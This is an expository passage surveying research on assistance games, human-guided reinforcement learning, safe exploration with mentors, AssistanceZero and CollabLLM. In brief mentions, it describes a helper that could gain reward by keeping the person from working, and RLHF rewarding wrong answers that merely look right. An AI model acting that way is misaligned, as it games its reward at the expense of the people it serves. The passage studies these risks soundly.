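The literal person who wants an L starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape, which is the danger Milli and Dragan describe. But the literal robot's 75% comes from building an L for everybody, so anyone who wants the side shape can get it only from the pragmatic robot. This fits Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's argument that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the model of the person is inaccurate. In this game, the pragmatic robot also does better on average if more than a third of the people who want an L think to start on top.

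### Agreeing on a code

Signals work only if the person and the robot interpret them the same way. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for blue and blue for red would work just as well, as long as the robot expected it. People usually settle on the obvious pairing, but many tasks don't have one. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studies a person who is still finding out which of several options is best and tells a robot which one to try. If the person uses these orders only as a code for what they have learned, the pair can learn as fast as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the orders differently from how the person meant them.

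The person and the helper may be able to learn a code through repetition. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a game that lasts T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the previous one, and takes an action. The helper sees only the action and responds, then both see the reward.

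One obstacle is the number of possible codes. With eight preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the helper's policy as a menu, with one response for each of the person's actions. The person then picks whichever item suits them best. Adding an item never makes the menu worse, but it helps less when the menu already has good items. This diminishing benefit is called *submodularity*, and efficient methods for such problems guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

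The paper therefore measures *assistance regret* as

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward earned).

The paper's algorithms keep the total shortfall over T rounds from growing faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the upper bound on the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Halving that bound takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the person can use to announce a new policy, the total grows no faster than about √T, and halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds.

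Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e share in every game, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised programs could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The limit applies to the worst case, so players may do much better in a particular game.

To reach the guarantee, the person changes their policy rarely and the helper adapts quickly. The helper needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. The person's job is harder because they must plan for both players and then carry out their own half. Real people won't calculate this, though they could still help by keeping their signals consistent. The guarantee also assumes that the preferences don't depend on earlier rounds and that each round consists of one action and one response.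 Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with a single preference, such as cooking a meal together.

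## Who should explore, and how can the person guide it?

A helper can know what someone wants without knowing how to achieve it. Most of the helpers described so far avoid this problem because their tasks are small enough to solve by planning once the goal is known. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks will be too large for this, and suggest that the helper should then learn how to act from the person, using the person's actions to guide its own trial and error. It would start by imitating the person but, unlike a behaviour-cloning program, it would also see the resulting rewards, so it could stop copying the person's habits when it found something that worked better.

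### One path in a million

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two doors, and only one of the 2²⁰ possible paths ends in a reward. A learner that picks doors at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. At a minute per attempt, it would wait about two years for its first success. Until then, every attempt ends without a reward, so its failures don't help it choose better doors.

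Now suppose a person who knows the task fairly well picks the right door 80% of the time. They get all 20 right with probability 0.8²⁰, or about once in 87 attempts. The person fails nearly 99% of the time, but the learner gets its first reward in an hour and a half. It can then repeat the successful path every time, which the person could not do.

*Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Driessens and Džeroski, 2004) gives a harder example. Ten toy blocks can be stacked in nearly 59 million ways, but only one arrangement has every block on the floor. A learner that moves blocks at random almost never reaches it. Even when the learner is one move away, only one of its 73 possible moves is right.

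### Early ways to guide a learner

In Clouse and Utgoff's *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992), a person watches the learner practice and supplies an action when they think it necessary. The learner carries out that action and learns from the result. Otherwise, it follows its own developing policy.

Clouse later had the learner ask for help itself. One version asked at regular intervals, and another asked whenever the learner's estimates for all its available actions were close together. The second rule works badly in a maze, where a wrong turn usually adds only a couple of steps, so the estimates are close together even when the learner has learned the way.

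According to Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, the teacher in Clouse and Utgoff's method influences the learner only indirectly, through what happens after the suggested action. A learner with poor estimates may therefore misjudge good advice. Rosenstein and Barto also let it learn directly from the difference between the teacher's action and its own. In their method, the action actually taken is a blend:

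a = k × (a_L + a_E) + (1 − k) × a_T,

where a_L is the learner's choice, a_E is a random variation for exploration and a_T is the teacher's choice. When k is 0 the teacher has full control, and when k is 1 the learner does.

They tested this on steering a simulated ship through a current. The teacher was a simple program that always pointed the ship straight at the goal. Under the teacher, the ship took 1,111 seconds to arrive, about twice the minimum of 537. In each part of the water, k rose as the learner gained experience there. The ship reached the goal on the first trial. The learner then improved on its teacher, quickly for about 100 trials and more slowly after that.

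In another test, a person used a mouse to guide a simulated robot arm that put pegs into slots. After five to ten trials, the arm had learned to propose movements of its own, but only the person knew which slot was the target. The person let the arm make most of the movements and nudged it when it headed for the wrong slot.

Driessens and Džeroski, developing work Driessens had published in 2002, had the guide control whole rounds. Their learner uses *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of the total future reward after each action in each state. The procedure is:

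1. A guide, which may be a person or a simple program, plays a round from start to finish.
2. The learner records each state, action and reward as though it had played the round itself.
3. It works backwards from the end. If the last move earned a reward of 1 and each earlier step counts for 10% less, the last move gets a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and so on.
4. It fits a general rule to these values, so that it can estimate them for states it has not seen.
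5. It plays rounds of its own, mostly choosing actions with high estimates, and updates the rule from the results.

With one kind of general rule, the learner could make good progress at unstacking the ten blocks after five guided rounds. It learned nothing useful from even 100 perfect demonstrations when it used another kind, based on a decision tree. Perfect demonstrations contain no bad moves, so the tree learned to tell how far each state was from the goal, but not which moves to avoid. It did better when guided rounds alternated with its own attempts. It also did well with a guide that made every other move at random, because it could compare the mistakes with the good moves.

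The timing of help also mattered. In a task of putting one particular block on another, the tree-based learner could request demonstrations from starting positions where it had failed, which lowered its failure rate from 11% to 3.9%.

Driessens and Džeroski also tried Tetris, using a guide that followed four simple rules and cleared 6.3 lines per game. The learner eventually cleared more than 12. A better guide, which cleared 16.7, produced a better learner, though the learner's score rose by less than the guide's. Other methods of the time scored about ten times as high, so the result shows that a learner can outperform a weak guide, but it shows little about the best way to play Tetris.

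A person's demonstrations may make random exploration unnecessary. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* describes a method by Abbeel and Ng that records a person operating a machine, builds a model of how the machine responds, and plans the best policy for that model. If the policy works badly on the real machine, the method adds the failed attempt to its data and repeats the process. Abbeel and Ng prove that the method eventually finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the person, for machines whose behaviour fits certain mathematical assumptions.

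*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *planned* assistance, which arrives at a set time, from *interactive* assistance, which can arrive at any point. Interactive help can respond to the learner's mistakes, but somebody has to keep watching. People also don't always give the help the designer expects. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people who could only reward or punish a learner used those signals to suggest what it should do next, while the learner treated them as feedback on what it had just done. The learner's performance improved once people had a separate way to give guidance.

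### Robots that people can correct

Guidance matters more for physical robots, because exploring through random movements is slow and can break things. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small set of demonstrations and a program that recognises success from camera images. The robot then practises while a person watches. When it gets stuck, the person steers it out with a hand controller, then gives back control. The robot learns from both the corrections and its own attempts, and needs fewer corrections as it improves.

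The tasks included inserting a memory card into a circuit board, fitting a timing belt and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and finished 1.8 times as fast. Imitation copies the person's hesitations along with their skill, whereas reinforcement learning favours faster solutions because it gives later rewards less weight.

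The same approach works with larger models trained for many tasks. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) that its robots learned from demonstrations, corrections and their own practice. A second network estimated which actions had brought the robot closer to success than expected, and the robot learned to favour those actions. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

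These robots still depended on people to choose the tasks and define success. But unlike in plain imitation, the demonstrations did not limit the robots' speed or reliability.

### Language models as guided explorers

Language models are the largest example of imitation followed by improvement. A model is first pre-trained to imitate human text. It then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. The reward may come from a model of human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer.

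A common version of reinforcement learning compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group. If a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.125. Each correct attempt is then 0.875 above average and each wrong one is 0.125 below. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so imitation first has to make success common enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

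The gains from exploration can be large. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first training it on worked solutions in the desired style. The model's accuracy on a 2024 US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Some tasks can be learned without imitation. The 2016 Go program AlphaGo began by copying human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and beat it 100 games to none. One side wins every game in self-play, so even two terrible players get a useful reward. Random attempts at proving a theorem rarely provide such a reward, because a random string of words is almost never a proof.

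### Does the second stage add anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that the second stage mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts, often hundreds.

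Two problems are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves each of them 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time but has stopped finding the approach that solves the other:

| | Average solved in one attempt | Average solved in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

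Training has made the model much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but has reduced the range of problems it can solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that a correct answer may come from bad reasoning. This is a serious concern for competitions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, because random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage. But guessing can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found, because they checked some of the reasoning by hand and saw the same pattern in programming, where an answer has to pass tests.

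Another reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the original model could not solve no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest on tasks the original model had done worst on. On some mathematics tests, however, they too found that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

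*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the question more directly. The researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model then handled longer combinations it had never practised, while a model trained to imitate correct solutions to the same two-step problems did not.

The 20-door task shows why the phrase "already contains" can mislead. A learner that picks each door correctly half the time does contain the right path, but finds it only about once in a million attempts, so a test of 1,000 attempts would not reliably detect it. If practice on shorter tasks raises the learner's accuracy to 90% per door, it finds the path about 12% of the time. It would be odd to say this success is nothing new just because its probability was never exactly zero.

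By 2026, models were solving problems for which there was no human solution to copy. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

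These results show that a model that starts by imitating people can do more than repeat what they have already worked out. They don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because larger pre-trained models and longer reasoning also help. Measuring its contribution would require testing the same model on the same problems before its second stage of training. Yue and colleagues identified a real drawback of some training runs, but it now looks specific to those runs rather than a general limit.

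### When the person is the one exploring

So far the person has known what is worth doing and the helper has had to find out, but sometimes the person is the one who has to find out. Someone arranging a new desk may not know which layout they'll like until they've worked at it for a day. A helper that treats their first arrangement as their preference could keep them from finding a better one.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this in a very simple setting. A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of levers, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. In each round:

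1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards they have seen so far.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The pair's regret is the total average reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. The robot must reduce this regret without seeing any rewards, so it learns only from the person's suggestions.

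If the person already knows what they like and only slips occasionally, the robot can simply pull the arm they have suggested most often. Suppose the better of two arms is worth 0.8 on average and the other 0.2, and the person suggests the better one 90% of the time. The paper's bound on the total expected regret is

(0.8 − 0.2) / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 1.5,

however many rounds they play. A learner that has to discover the best arm for itself can't do this in general, because its regret keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

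### A slip or an experiment?

The same robot can do lasting harm to someone who is still learning. Suppose a person's usual tea is always worth 0.5 to them. A new tea is worth 1 on four days out of five and 0 on the fifth, for an average of 0.8. Their first cup of the new tea happens to be a bad one, so they go back to the usual one. If they order at random one day in ten, they will eventually try the new tea again and discover that it's better.

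Now a robot fetches the tea and assumes the person knows their own taste. It sees them ask for the usual tea nearly every day and treats the occasional request for the new one as a slip, so it keeps bringing the usual tea. The person never gets a second cup of the new tea, so their requests don't change, and the robot becomes more confident. The person loses an average of 0.3 a day for as long as this continues.

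Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of trap exists even for a person who always suggests whatever has worked best so far. If the robot pulls the most frequently suggested arm, the pair will, with positive probability, settle permanently on the worse arm. The person could also get stuck alone, but a robot that modeled them as learning could get them unstuck.

The robot would explore on the person's behalf. It usually follows the person's most frequent suggestion, but it also keeps pulling every arm, less and less often, so the person gradually gets accurate information about all of them. As long as the person suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other, the average regret per round falls to zero.

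### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

One of the simplest ways to choose between arms is *win-stay-lose-shift*, in which the person repeats an arm that has just paid out and otherwise switches at random. On its own, this rule works poorly. If one arm pays 1 in 80% of rounds and the other pays 1 in 20%, the person chooses the worse arm in a fifth of rounds on average and never improves.

With a robot's help, the same rule can do as well as the best possible learning strategy. After the robot pulls arm 3, the person suggests arm 3 again if it paid out and a different arm if it didn't. The robot can therefore work out and remember every reward, and use any strategy to choose the next arm.

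Chan and colleagues also prove that some communication is unavoidable. If the robot is to pick the best of N equally likely arms with an error probability of at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. For 16 arms and a 5% error rate, that is 2.8 bits. The person doesn't have to be trying to teach, but their choices have to reveal something.

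The experiments used four arms, 50 rounds and simulated people who learned in different ways. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each type, then measured how much total reward it added or took away compared with the person playing alone:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot models this correctly | Robot assumes they already know the best arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
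| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to each arm's chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy rule that favours uncertain arms | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot treated a learner as someone who already knew the best arm, its help was usually worse than none. With the correct model, an assisted win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. The near-optimal learner had little to gain from help and did slightly worse with it, probably because the robot was imperfectly trained.

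The robot also needed the right model of how the person learns. A robot trained to help people who use win-stay-lose-shift lowered the reward of people who mostly chose the arm that had done best so far. A robot trained on that second group helped all four of the weaker learners at least a little.

In another version, the robot goes first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. It learned to begin by pulling all the arms about equally, so the person could learn about them. Then it let the person choose and observed their choices, and for the remaining rounds it pulled the arm they seemed to prefer. A robot trained with people who already knew the best arm skipped the exploration. Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful here, because each informative choice also used up a round.

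Chan later criticised the paper for using a setting so simple that it may be uninteresting. The setting has no changing circumstances and no real people, and the paper doesn't explain how to build the idea into a practical system. Chan now thinks the value of win-stay-lose-shift was fairly obvious, and that the main contribution was the proof that it can matter whether a robot models learning. Chan says hardly anyone in AI safety has built on the work.

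The criticism of the setting seems fair, but an ordinary music service could make the tea robot's mistake by playing only what someone already listens to. The experiments don't show how often this happens with real people, who can insist on the new tea or buy it themselves.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Having a robot try every option for the person is a poor idea if one of the options is dangerous. Bignold and colleagues give the example of someone who eats some berries and falls ill, learning from experience what a friend could have told them beforehand. If the berries are deadly, the person won't survive to use what they learned, so only the friend's warning can help.

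No exploration strategy can guarantee good results when a mistake may be permanent. Suppose a button either doubles a robot's reward from then on or destroys the robot, and the robot can find out which only by pressing it. Pressing it risks destruction, but a robot that never presses it may miss the larger reward. The standard guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake or start again.

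Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead lets the learner hand over individual decisions to an advisor. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works. It picks a plausible one and follows the best plan for it, but delegates when the next action might be a trap. Because the advisor never enters traps, the learner can rule out any hypothesis under which the advisor's action is unsafe.

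Kosoy assumes only that the advisor avoids traps and takes the best action with at least some minimum probability, so the advisor doesn't have to be an expert. If that minimum is 10% and pressing the button is the best choice, the learner can expect to see the advisor press it within about ten delegations. In that case, the chance that the advisor never presses it in 50 delegations is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. So if the learner delegates 50 times and the advisor never presses the button, the learner can reasonably leave it alone.

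Kosoy proves that the learner's average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero as it plans over longer periods, even though it never gets to start over. The proof assumes that the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite and that one of the hypotheses describes the world correctly.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the restriction to small worlds. Their learner considers a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. This pessimism would hardly ever let it try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act and learns from what happens. Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

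They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designers don't have to list the events they are worried about. The result again requires the truth to be among the learner's models, and the idealised learner needs far more computing power than any real machine has. The result also doesn't cover kinds of disaster that have already happened.

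Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, also let the learner apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. Someone who has learned not to eat one red berry needn't ask about every other berry on the bush. Under standard assumptions for this kind of learning, they prove that both the total loss and the number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the task. If the number of questions equaled the square root of the number of steps, for example, the learner would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the share of steps that needed help would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

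All three methods need the learner to ask before it acts. If a car recognises an unfamiliar situation only once it has started to skid, the mentor has no time to answer. The methods also need a mentor who already knows how to avoid disaster. A person can safely learn which teas they like alongside a robot, but they can't be its mentor if they don't yet know which berries are poisonous.

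## Do systems trained to help do better than systems trained to copy?

The most direct comparison comes from a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one helper to assist and two to copy, then measured how much each helped someone build a house. Carroll and colleagues had made a similar comparison in Overcooked, but the helper they trained only to copy never played with real people.

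### A house only the person can see

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees a transparent outline of the house they must build, but the helper doesn't. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so a system trained to copy people can repeat any action it has seen a person take. The players share a reward, gaining a point for every change that brings the grid closer to the finished house and losing one for every change that takes it further away.

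The houses came from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some aside for testing. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. No helper could list them all and keep a probability for each, as the helper in the door game does with wood, food and gold. But a helper can do a lot without knowing the whole plan. Once someone has outlined a rectangle on the ground, the helper can dig out the foundation whatever the roof will look like, and only the final decorations depend on the details of the design.

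### How trial and error taught a helper to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. They kept a simulated person's policy fixed and trained the helper alongside it. The helper easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but without the plan it built none of the house on average.

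The scoring helps to explain why. If a block is right with probability p, placing it earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained helper is nearly always wrong, so the clearest early lesson is to stop placing and breaking blocks. Once it has stopped, better guesses no longer earn it anything. The reward is also noisy, because it includes points from the person's actions and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. PPO had to learn from this one number both what the person wanted and what to do about it.

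Laidlaw and colleagues raised the helper's share of the house to 7% by making several changes to the training. One change was to reward the helper only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such a helper could earn more reward by doing the job itself and keeping the person from working.

### Four outputs and a search

Their solution, also called AssistanceZero, learns to predict the person separately from learning to act. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go through self-play. A neural network reads the history of the round and produces four outputs:

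1. a probability for each action the helper could take next
2. an estimate of the total reward still to come
3. for each position in the grid, the probability of each kind of block being there in the finished house
4. a probability for each action the person might take next

AlphaZero needs only the first two, because the rules of chess determine the next position and the winner. In the building game, the next state also depends on the person, and the reward depends on a house the helper can't see. Predicting the house and the person's next action fills these gaps, so the helper can plan by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations of the round. At each step of a simulation, the search picks the helper's action with the highest value of

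Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Here h is the history so far, Q(h, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried action a from h, and π(a | h) is the network's probability for that action. N(h) is the number of simulations that have tried any action from h, N(h, a) is the number that tried a, and c sets the weight given to π. The formula favours actions that have worked well, but also actions that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. The search then draws the person's action from the network's predictions and estimates the points by averaging over the network's predictions of the house. When it reaches a new history, it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward and starts another simulation.

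After each batch of practice, the network learns to predict the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the person's actual actions and the actual house. The training program has access to the house, so it gives the network the right answer for every position at every step. A helper that does nothing can therefore still learn what people tend to build, and can start building once its guesses are good enough.

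The network's input also records which player last changed each position, so the network can distinguish the person's blocks from the helper's. Only the person's blocks are evidence about the house. The copier in the two-button game failed to make this distinction.

With a simulated person based on behaviour cloning, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158. Search was useful for training the network, but the trained helper did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched search off and took actions straight from the network.

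### Eight models of a builder

A helper trained with a simulated person may not suit real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating one. They recorded five people building houses over 18 rounds, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. Two of the models ignored these recordings and used reinforcement learning to build as well as possible. Three were behaviour clones, trained on the rounds alone, the rounds with help, or both. The other three combined each of these clones with planning. The table shows the two reward-based models and the versions of the others that used all the recordings:

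| Model of the person | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average logarithmic loss on the actions real people took when building alone. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the real action a probability of about 15%, and 12.23 means about five in a million. The reward-maximising models predicted people very badly and built far too fast. The clones predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated over the round, as they did for the copier in the kart game.

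The combined method, called piKL, searches for actions that earn reward, using the clone's probabilities as π in the search formula. It therefore favors actions that a person might take and that help build the house. The constant c sets the balance between reward and the clone's probabilities. With c at 10, the model had built 39% of the house after three minutes, faster than real people, and with c at 50 it had built 21%. Laidlaw and colleagues used a value of 30.

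They then trained a helper with each of the eight models and tested each helper with all eight. The combined models produced the best helpers and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. The PPO model was close to Fern and colleagues' assumption that people act near-rationally. That assumption had worked well in a kitchen with eight recipes, but it didn't describe people well when they could build a wall in any order they liked.

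### Two copiers and a helper

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the two copying helpers to resemble stages in the training of language models. For the first, they had a behaviour clone build 10,000 houses, deleted the house plans from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action without them. As a helper, this network acted mainly when it was confident about what the person would do next, much like a program that autocompletes code. The second started from the first and learned to imitate an experienced player who had acted as the helper in recordings of human play.

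With a simulated person based on the combined model, the results were:

| Helper | Person's actions | House finished | Share built by the helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | 90.0% | |
| Copies builders | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Copies a human helper | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house several times: alone, with the system trained to copy a human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. On average, they rated the copier's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Several liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

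AssistanceZero clearly won, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a system to help rather than to copy. The copier learned from only nine recorded rounds of one person helping, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to get the most out of them. AssistanceZero practised at length and was given the correct house during training. A copier trained on thousands of recorded rounds might do much better. However, the PPO helper also practised at length for the same shared reward and achieved almost nothing, so training a system to help also requires an effective learning method.

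The experiment also covers only one game, in which everyone's goal is to build a house. It doesn't include a helper trained on human ratings, the usual last stage of training for language models. More than half of a helper's actions in this game are movements, and Laidlaw and colleagues thought raters would struggle to say whether moving left was more helpful than moving up.

### What kind of helper is a chatbot?

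The first two stages of training a language-model assistant both teach it to copy. In pre-training, the model learns to imitate human text, usually without any record of what the writers were trying to achieve. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate written examples of how a good assistant replies. A model trained only in these two stages would resemble the system trained to copy a human helper in Minecraft, though it would have far more examples to learn from.

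The third stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), rewards replies that a model of human ratings scores highly. This differs from copying because a reply can do well even if nobody would have written it. It isn't quite assistance either, because the score depends on whether a rater approves of the reply, not on whether the person gets what they wanted. A rater may approve of a wrong answer that looks right.

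Rating one reply at a time also discourages questions. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Raters give 10 points to an answer that fits what they meant, 2 to an answer that doesn't, and 4 to a clarifying question. Guessing earns 6 points on average, so training favours it. If raters scored the whole conversation, the model could ask first and then answer correctly, perhaps earning 9 points if they took one off for the annoyance of the question.

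Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, describe this as a general fault of training on single replies. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification only 15% of the time on a set of questions labelled as ambiguous.

### One policy for learning and acting

A designer could respond by building two parts, one that works out what the person wants and another that acts on the result. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues call this design *reward learning* and argue instead for assistance, in which a single policy both learns about the goal and acts on it. Shah, who discussed the paper on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, credits this idea to Fern and colleagues and to the work on assistance games, and says the paper explains why it is a good one.

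In one of his examples, a robot is baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three use the same crust, so the robot can make it now and ask Alice about the filling when she gets home. A robot that has to settle what Alice wants before it starts cooking can't plan this way. It has to either guess the filling or wait until she is back to make the crust.

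A second example is choosing which questions to ask. A new household robot might sensibly start by asking when you like to eat dinner. If its only job at this stage is to learn your preferences, it might also ask what colour you would paint the house and where you would hide if aliens landed, since those are also preferences. To see that the last question can wait, the robot has to consider how it is likely to use the answer, but the divided design leaves that to the other part.

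The third is a kitchen where the robot starts with an obviously useful task, such as loading the dishwasher. While doing this, it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl. The robot learns what the person wants and helps with it in the same session, whereas a reward learner would watch one whole pie being made before helping with the next.

The two designs are equivalent if all communication happens before any action. The argument for a single policy therefore matters only when the helper can learn something partway through the job. It also counts against helpers that use hindsight optimisation, because that method assigns no value to asking questions. AssistanceZero predicts the goal separately from choosing an action, but Shah's objection doesn't apply to it because its search accounts for what the helper will learn from the person's next move.

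Shah points out that the argument is about what a system does, not how designers train it. Designers could use human ratings to train either kind of system. The paper also assumes ideal planners and leaves open how to build them.

### Rewarding whole conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to turn a chat into an assistance game. The actions are messages, and the goal is a written task description hidden from the assistant. One language model plays the user, and another judges at the end whether the task is done. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden even from the user. The assistant would then get no reward for code that looks right but fails the hidden tests.

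CollabLLM comes close to this. Wu and colleagues score each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. A language model plays a user with a goal the assistant can't see, and the score of a reply is the average, over several simulated continuations, of

success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement.

How success is measured depends on the task. For a programming task, it could be whether the program passes its tests. Length is the amount of text in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily length is penalized. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The assistant then learns to prefer replies with higher scores.

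In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also removes common words and converts everything to lower case, which the user didn't ask for. A judge that sees only the immediate reply rates this code above a question about what the user needs. When the score includes the next two turns, the question scores higher because it leads to a program that works.

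Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, this way. On simulated tasks, it did 18.5% better on average than the best comparison, the same model instructed to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest; in mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% over the original and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The model that was only told to ask questions took longer than the original, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones.

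The trained model wasn't very good at telling when to ask, however. On a set of questions unlike those it had trained on, it behaved as follows:

| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when the question is clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama model | 16% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 72% |

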